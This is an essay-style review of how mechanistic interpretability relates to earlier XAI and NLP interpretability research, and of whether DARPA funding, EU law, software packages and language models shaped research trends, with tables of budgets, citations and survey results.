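As mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year for reinventing probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to see what information they contain. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one blog post had already been published, and suspected that many of them didn't require the autoencoder the post used.

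Some work in mechanistic interpretability has clear precedents. NLP researchers were already rewriting word representations as sparse combinations of more meaningful parts in 2018 and 2019, before mechanistic researchers became excited about sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023.

Newcomers could also miss old criticisms. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A successful probe therefore proved little without a suitable baseline for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about saliency maps in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe say recent work with linear probes and sparse autoencoders has inherited several weaknesses of the older probes, including a lack of causal evidence.

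According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who quote nobody in particular, mechanistic researchers responded that their detailed accounts gave deeper insight into models. Nanda rewrote one project to suit academic readers and a peer-reviewed venue, but conceded that this kind of outreach had not extended to specialised NLP venues. Olah's explanation of the name "mechanistic interpretability" is also a partial defence, since he chose it to distance his work from saliency maps and made no claim about NLP research.

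The complaint that mechanistic researchers failed to cite earlier work is stronger than the complaint that their research was not new. The sparse methods of 2018 and 2019 were a precedent, but they dealt with word representations, whereas by mid-2024 mechanistic researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

### The community's own reviews

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on inner interpretability, its term for any method of understanding a network's internal structures and representations. It sorted the methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations, which gave research on internals the detailed categories that most XAI taxonomies lacked. It then divided each group into intrinsic methods, applied during training, and post-hoc methods, applied afterwards. This is close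 to XAI's distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation, except that an intrinsic method may make a network easier to study without making it fully readable.

Like the XAI taxonomies, this scheme separates some related methods. For example, techniques for continual learning, which lets a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, appear under both weights and neurons. Räuker and colleagues acknowledged the problem but thought an engineer would care more about which part of a network a method works on than about when someone applies it.

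They also judged most interpretability research unproductive, saying that researchers too often treated a hypothesis as a conclusion, for instance by deciding what a neuron detects from the look of a generated image. As one remedy, they favoured a contest in which one team plants a flaw in a network and other people try to find it with interpretability tools. XAI reviewers had likewise urged researchers to test whether explanations help people. The contest would test this with engineers and a known right answer.

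Bereska and Gavves divided interpretability into four approaches:

- **Behavioural:** studies how outputs depend on inputs.
- **Attributional:** uses gradients to trace an output to parts of the input.
- **Concept-based:** looks for high-level concepts in a network's representations.
- **Mechanistic:** works out the causal steps from input to output.

Bereska and Gavves's taxonomy separates methods that XAI reviewers usually group together. It classes LIME and Shapley values as behavioural and integrated gradients as attributional, although all three score input features. The division depends on whether a method needs access to the model's internals, much like XAI's distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Bereska and Gavves also wrote that mechanistic interpretability differs from other approaches mainly in its ambition and its AI safety motivation. Whether a study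 counts as mechanistic therefore depends partly on the researcher's motives, so the technical taxonomy also draws on the cultural meaning of "mechanistic".

Some researchers compared the move towards studying models' internals to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that contrasting mechanisms with behaviour is misleading. Researchers who patch a component judge its role by how the output changes, and unusual failures often suggest which mechanism to look for.

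A 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues focuses on open problems in the field. Its 29 authors include David Bau, who co-wrote Gilpin and colleagues' XAI review, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper on TCAV, so at least a few people worked in both communities.

Williams and colleagues criticise Sharkey and colleagues, along with Bereska and Gavves, for often writing as if every network had one true set of parts. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several finer ones, depending on the settings the researcher chooses. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling any one level correct. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network similarly depends on what someone wants to explain or control. Speith had made a similar argument about taxonomies of XAI methods.

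The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. An ordinary probe meets only the first requirement, but it becomes mechanistic if the researcher then changes the activations along the direction it found and observes the effect. Methods that trace behaviour to training data usually meet neither requirement, but the survey includes them because researchers increasingly combine them with mechanistic analysis.

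Barez and colleagues divide the wider field into five families, the same four as Bereska and Gavves plus probing. They cite the earlier review, so they may have taken the four categories from it, as reviewers did with earlier reviews in XAI. But they also question whether understanding a model makes it safer. Many researchers have based their work on this assumption, which Barez and colleagues consider largely untested.

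### A small count of citations between reviews

Reference lists give a rough idea of whether these writers used the major XAI reviews. The table counts citations of five works: Lipton's essay and the reviews by Guidotti and colleagues, Gilpin and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

| Citing work | Part counted | Works cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | reference list | Lipton, Gilpin, Adadi and Berrada | 3 |
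| *Mechanistic?* | reference list | Lipton | 1 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | reference list | Barredo Arrieta | 1 |
| Bereska and Gavves | introduction and comparison of approaches | none | 0 |
| Barez and colleagues | surveys they build on | none | 0 |

Five citing works are only an illustration. The two zeros cover only the passages where the writers relate their work to earlier research, and either team may cite one of the five elsewhere. The total for Räuker and colleagues includes Lipton because they quote his description of the field's motivations as "diverse" and "discordant".

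Papers sometimes cited a review without using it. *Toward Transparent AI*, by Räuker and colleagues, mentioned Gilpin and colleagues' review mainly to set it aside as old and mostly about methods outside the paper's scope. Yet one of the review's three main categories, representation, covers the paper's subject.

A low total does not always mean neglect, either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite only one of the five, but they also cite newer reviews by Speith, Schwalbe and Finzel, and Ali and colleagues. Barez and colleagues are a clearer case of neglect, since none of the eight surveys they say they build on is a general review of XAI, though they do cite LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Reviewers of mechanistic interpretability may simply prefer to cite methods, as XAI researchers in computer science do.

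There is less evidence about citations in the other direction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the reviews by Räuker, by Bereska and Gavves, and by Sharkey, but this is expected because their survey is about mechanistic interpretability. A fairer test would use general XAI surveys published since 2023, excluding those limited to one family of methods, such as Sarpong and Commey's.

### Attempts to join the traditions

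#### One formula for inputs and components

Shichang Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should treat feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution (scoring a model's internal parts) as one problem.

The lender's formula from the worked example, 2 × income − 3 × debts, shows what inputs and components have in common. Network B computes it with two hidden units. The first holds income − debts, and the second holds debts. Each score below is the applicant's value minus the average person's, multiplied by how much the output changes when that value rises by 1.

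| Scored item | Applicant | Average person | Effect of raising it by 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 3 | 2 | +2 |
| Debts | 1 | 2 | −3 | +3 |
| First hidden unit | 3 | 1 | 2 | +4 |
| Second hidden unit | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The first two scores are the SHAP values, and the last two match the results of activation patching. Each pair sums to 5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average person's. For data attribution, the lender would ask how the applicant's score would change if the training data had not included a particular past borrower.

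Mechanistic researchers already benefit from this similarity. Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each component, or 10,000 patched runs to test 10,000 components. Attribution patching, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe, uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

The shortcut also reintroduces a known fault. If a component's effect has levelled off, its gradient is zero and it gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues showed the same problem for inputs in 2017, so someone who knew both literatures could have predicted it. Michael Hanna and colleagues have since adapted the idea behind integrated gradients to circuits, to make the results more faithful.

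The common formula doesn't show what a hidden unit represents. A score of +4 shows that the first hidden unit matters, but not that it represents income minus debts. Finding that out is most of the work in a mechanistic explanation.

#### Mechanistic work as a branch of XAI

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability within XAI as a post-hoc, model-specific approach, so XAI readers can find it in a taxonomy they already know. But "post-hoc" is too narrow, because Räuker et al. and Barez et al. also cover ways of training networks so that their internals are easier to understand.

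The two vocabularies can also conflict. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort mechanistic methods by "scope", meaning the part of the network under study, such as a neuron or a circuit. Elsewhere in their article, "scope" has its usual XAI meaning of local or global. Their definition of mechanistic methods also includes those that observe the network without intervening in it, so an ordinary probe is mechanistic in their taxonomy but not in Barez and colleagues'.

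Williams and colleagues put mechanistic interpretability on a different branch of XAI, based on who needs the explanation. They first separate models that are interpretable by design from attempts to interpret black boxes, then divide those attempts into explanations for non-specialists and explanations for theorists. Mechanistic work falls in the second group. This classification describes the aims of mechanistic research better than "post-hoc, model-specific" does, but it is less useful for attribution, which specialists also use, as Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey showed.

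#### Shared meetings

Researchers have also tried to connect the communities through shared meetings, without agreeing on a taxonomy. The organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel in 2023, and the panel discussed the divide. Established NLP researchers have spoken at mechanistic meetings, including a 2024 workshop at ICML. People at shared meetings can learn of one another's results even if they disagree about definitions, but the meetings reach only those who attend. The meetings that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe connect mechanistic researchers with NLP researchers, and would do little for someone who applies Grad-CAM to medical scans.

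### Wasteful duplication or useful independence

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the division has led researchers to duplicate work and learn less from one another. On this view, researchers who rediscovered probes and their weaknesses could have spent that time on better experiments. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that the field can look more united than it is because NLP researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic".

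Yet they also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. It brought in new money and people from outside machine learning, and by 2024 mechanistic interpretability was the topic that most excited many prospective PhD students. The community also gave more attention to problems such as separating the unrelated things a single neuron responds to.

Chu and Evans's work on how new ideas struggle to spread in large fields suggests that separation may also have helped research on circuits. A small community with its own forums may have given this research time to develop before it had to compete with LIME and SHAP for attention. This is conjecture, since nobody can observe how the same research would have fared inside XAI.

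The community could have had its own funders and forums and still drawn on earlier research. Reading more widely would have taken little effort and could have prevented some repeated mistakes, so the waste was probably avoidable even if the independence was valuable. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra and several other NLP researchers, keeps AI safety as its purpose while tracing current methods to much older work. But none of the surveys it builds on is a general review of XAI, so mechanistic researchers seem to be drawing closer to NLP interpretability faster than to XAI.

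## Funding, law, software and models as rival explanations

XAI researchers had reasons besides reviews for choosing their topics. A US defence agency paid for some kinds of research, the European Union regulated automated decisions, free software made some methods easy to try, and language models raised problems that the early methods did not fit. Each of these changes can be dated as before or after the large surveys of 2018 and 2019.

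### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015, asked for proposals in August 2016 and funded the research from May 2017 to 2021. XAITK, the website for the programme's software, lists three technical areas: explainable models and interfaces, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation. Eleven teams worked on the first area and one on the second, while the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Each of the eleven teams had to build both a model and an interface that explained it to an end user.

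*Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (DARPA, 2019) gives the budget for 2018 to 2020, and the previous year's edition gives the 2017 figure.

| Fiscal year | XAI budget |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.09 million |
| 2018 | $17.45 million |
| 2019 | $18.83 million |
| 2020 (request) | $26.05 million |

These add up to about $73 million, but the 2020 figure may be too high, since DARPA had asked for $22 million for 2019 and later reported $18.83 million. The awards varied widely. Charles River Analytics, which led a team that included two universities, valued its four-year contract at nearly $8 million. One partner in the psychology team received $808,450 over four years, according to Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017).

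DARPA's clearest influence was probably on the field's name. Gunning and Aha explain that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that people could understand and researchers to draw on psychology. The phrase already existed, and DARPA's call for proposals cites a 2006 paper called "Building explainable artificial intelligence systems", but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search showed that it was rare until the programme began. The reviewers who put "explainable artificial intelligence" in their titles in 2018 and 2019 were using a name that DARPA had already promoted.

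The case that DARPA set the direction of research on methods is weaker, because its staff surveyed researchers for a year before writing the funding call and illustrated each of their three strategies with published work. LIME was the example of "model induction", DARPA's term for fitting an explainable model to a black box. Like a short review, the call divided the field into categories and picked out promising papers.

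The programme was also small compared with the field. Even if each of the twelve teams had published ten XAI papers a year for four years, they would have produced 480, less than a tenth of the 5,199 papers Jacovi found. DARPA funded other methods besides attribution. Some teams worked on saliency maps and others on network dissection. Charles River's team looked for the concepts a network represents internally, then added or removed those concepts to see how the output changed.

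In 2021 the programme's managers and its chief evaluator published their own assessment of it. About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' user studies, roughly 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. The evaluators had also developed a system for scoring the design of such studies. The managers reported some evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, because training a system to explain itself gives it extra information to learn from. DARPA had started by assuming a trade-off between explainability and performance, and its chart made that assumption famous.

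DARPA originally wanted a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and its March 2019 budget document still listed this as a goal for the following year. The managers later called it "a bridge too far" and settled for a descriptive model. They had also planned to test the teams on common problems but decided that a variety of problems would be more useful, which makes it harder to tell whose explanations worked best.

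The managers concluded that the DARPA programme had been a catalyst for XAI research, both among the teams it funded and elsewhere. However, they were judging their own work and did not compare XAI with a similar subject that DARPA had not funded. DARPA required its teams to test explanations on people, but only about 11% of the 2023–2025 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined reported such tests, which suggests that the programme had limited influence on researchers it did not fund. Funding may have mattered more in mechanistic interpretability, where charities concerned with AI safety supported a much smaller community.

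### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Such laws could steer research by creating demand for particular kinds of explanation. A bank that has to give reasons for each refusal needs a local method, while one that has to describe its system in general needs a global method.

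Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, which is part of the introduction. Recitals help courts interpret the rules but do not create rights by themselves.

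In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought this would be difficult for industry but would give computer scientists an opportunity to design explainable algorithms. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They pointed out that the promise of an explanation was in a recital, not in the binding articles, and they read the duty to provide information as covering how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that a duty to provide such information amounts to a right to explanation.

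The EU's Court of Justice moved towards the broader reading in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

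Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a more explicit right to an explanation. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions in which a human also took part. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

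Counterfactual explanations are the best example of a method that the law influenced. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell named the GDPR in the title of the 2017 paper that proposed them. They gave the example of telling a rejected applicant what income would have secured the loan, which is close to what the court suggested eight years later. The law cannot have inspired LIME in the same way, since Ribeiro and colleagues released their paper two months before the EU adopted the GDPR.

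There is little sign that legal compliance motivates most people who use XAI methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of 34 respondents (8.8%) gave it as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug or improve a model. With so few respondents, the true share for compliance could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 23%. The sample also suits the question poorly, because 24 respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. Staff at a bank that has to answer customers' complaints might well reply differently.

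The law may have affected how authors justified their research more than what research they did. Rong and colleagues found European data-protection law prominent in the reference lists of user studies. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that authors often said their methods were for high-stakes uses or for building trust, but seldom demonstrated such a use. He helped organise a 2023 workshop on applications of XAI and was surprised by how few application papers it received.

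### Free software and the choice of method

Srinivas and his co-authors ran the survey partly because they wondered whether the missing applications were hidden inside companies or in other academic fields. Its results are more informative about software than about law.

LIME and SHAP were both available as free Python packages before the large surveys appeared. A package can turn a method that would take days to program into a few lines of code. Packages for model-agnostic methods also work with almost any model a user has already built. Circuit analysis requires access to the network's internals and many decisions that a package cannot automate.

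DARPA also wanted its teams to produce software that others could reuse, and it made source code a condition of funding. But their toolkits were due at the end of the programme, in 2021, about five years after LIME's package became available.

Forty-three people answered the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues based their main results on the 34 who had used post-hoc methods and reported separately on the other nine, who had used only interpretable models. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method.

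| Reason | Post-hoc users (34) | Users of interpretable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| backed by rigorous research | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| friendly interface for end users | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Among the post-hoc users, 18 mentioned ease and 10 mentioned rigorous research. That fits the idea that available software guides their choices, though some of the gap could be chance. The nine users of interpretable models mentioned ease about as often but cared more about research backing. Nine people are too few to establish a difference, and people who give up post-hoc methods may already be unusually concerned with rigour.

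Respondents also had trouble judging methods on their merits. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight did not know which method to choose. For people who would otherwise have to guess, good documentation and popularity are reasonable grounds for choosing a method.

However, software does not seem to have made everyone use the same method. Feature attribution was by far the most common type of explanation, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 techniques. If each technique was mentioned at least once, LIME and SHAP together had at most ten mentions. Packages may therefore help explain why people chose attribution over other types of explanation, but in this mostly academic sample they did not determine which attribution technique people used.

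Only four respondents complained that they could not find an easy implementation, but this is weak evidence that software was rarely an obstacle. The survey covered methods that people had used, so it would miss someone who wanted to study a network's circuits, found no convenient tool and used SHAP instead.

### The move to language models

TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) presents DARPA's programme as a response to the difficulty of explaining deep learning, so the shift to deep learning had helped create demand for XAI before the programme began. The later move to large language models affected which explanations were useful.

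Attribution suits a model with a few meaningful inputs and one output. The lender's formula has two inputs, so a complete attribution is two numbers. An image classifier has many more inputs, but people can view the scores together as a map. A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, scoring how much each earlier token contributed to each answer token produces 219,900 numbers. Even a good summary of these scores might not show what the user wants to know, such as whether the model made up a fact or is following a hidden instruction.

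Language models also offered a new kind of explanation, since a user can ask the model to describe its reasoning. Eight of the 34 survey respondents had used explanations based on language models, twice as many as had used mechanistic methods. These explanations need no special package and are easy to read, but they may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite several studies of this question and note that they use incompatible definitions of faithfulness.

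Access to models also affects which explanation methods researchers can use. Many of the strongest language models are available only through a company's website or programming interface. Outsiders can change the prompt and observe the answer, but they cannot compute gradients or patch activations. Mechanistic research outside those companies therefore depends on models whose weights anyone can download.

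The conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed show a modest shift. They studied two editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the next table compares the combined earlier editions with the later ones. The paper counts are estimates from the published percentages.

| Subject of the paper | Earlier editions (about 244 papers) | Later editions (about 370 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| applications in computer vision | 48% | 44% |
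| applications in language | 24% | 30% |
| models other than neural networks | 17% | 14% |

Language became a more common application, but vision was still the most common, and all three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Mechanistic research grew over the same editions, even at NeurIPS, where the share of papers on language stayed at 23%. If that growth was real, researchers were not just following the supply of language models. But the comparison begins in 2023, after language models had become prominent, so it would miss any earlier shift.

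The change in models accounts for research on explaining systems that write long answers to open questions. The early reviews could hardly have directed researchers towards this work, because reviewers writing in 2018 and 2019 mostly discussed systems that sorted images, short texts or rows of data into classes.

### How reviews can pass these forces on

Reviews can spread the influence of a funder, a law or a software package to people who would not otherwise have encountered it, so they are not always a rival explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, adapted DARPA's chart for readers who may never have seen the agency's slides.

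Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 survey describes the GDPR as introducing, "to some extent", a right to obtain "meaningful explanations of the logic involved". The regulation's own phrase is "meaningful information about the logic involved", and legal scholars disagreed about whether "information" meant an explanation. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged the disagreement, but their wording favours one side. Anyone who repeats the altered quotation probably got it from a review rather than the regulation.

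Reviews can also make a package more popular. A reviewer who needs an example of a local, model-agnostic method is likely to pick LIME because readers can try it. Some readers install the package and cite LIME in their own papers, which gives the next reviewer a stronger reason to include it. Reviews may therefore have contributed to the popularity that survey respondents gave as their reason for choosing a method.

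This makes the effects hard to separate statistically. Suppose that authors who cite a survey use SHAP more often than other authors do, but that the difference disappears among those who have installed the SHAP package. The survey may have had no effect, with people who already used the package happening to cite it, or it may have led them to install the package. Both explanations fit the same data, so a researcher would have to find out whether people read the survey before or after they installed the package.

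### Comparing topics reviewed early and late

A better approach would be to compare a topic that reviewers covered early with a similar one they covered late. The two should have comparable funding, software, legal relevance and types of model, so that these factors affect both about equally. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of each topic's new papers that use the method the survey features most prominently.

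| Topic | 2017 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surveyed in 2018 | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| First surveyed in 2021 | 18% | 27% | +9 points |

The second topic gained nine points without a survey, so forces common to both topics could account for about nine points of the first topic's fifteen-point gain. The other six would be an estimate of the survey's effect, assuming the topics would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The researcher could check that assumption by comparing their trends before 2018. If surveys do have this effect, the second topic should also speed up after 2021.

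Similar comparisons could isolate the effects of the other forces. To measure DARPA's effect, researchers could compare the funded teams with applicants who narrowly missed funding, if DARPA released the rankings. For the GDPR, they could compare XAI papers on lending, which the regulation affects directly, with XAI papers on astronomy, which it does not. For software, they could compare attribution methods published in the same year with and without a package.

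General surveys are difficult to use here because those of 2018 and 2019 covered most of the main methods at once and left few topics unreviewed. Narrower surveys, such as those limited to counterfactuals or to one medical specialty, would give more variation in when topics were first reviewed. The researcher would also have to account for reviewers' preference for growing topics, which are more likely to have funding and well-maintained software.
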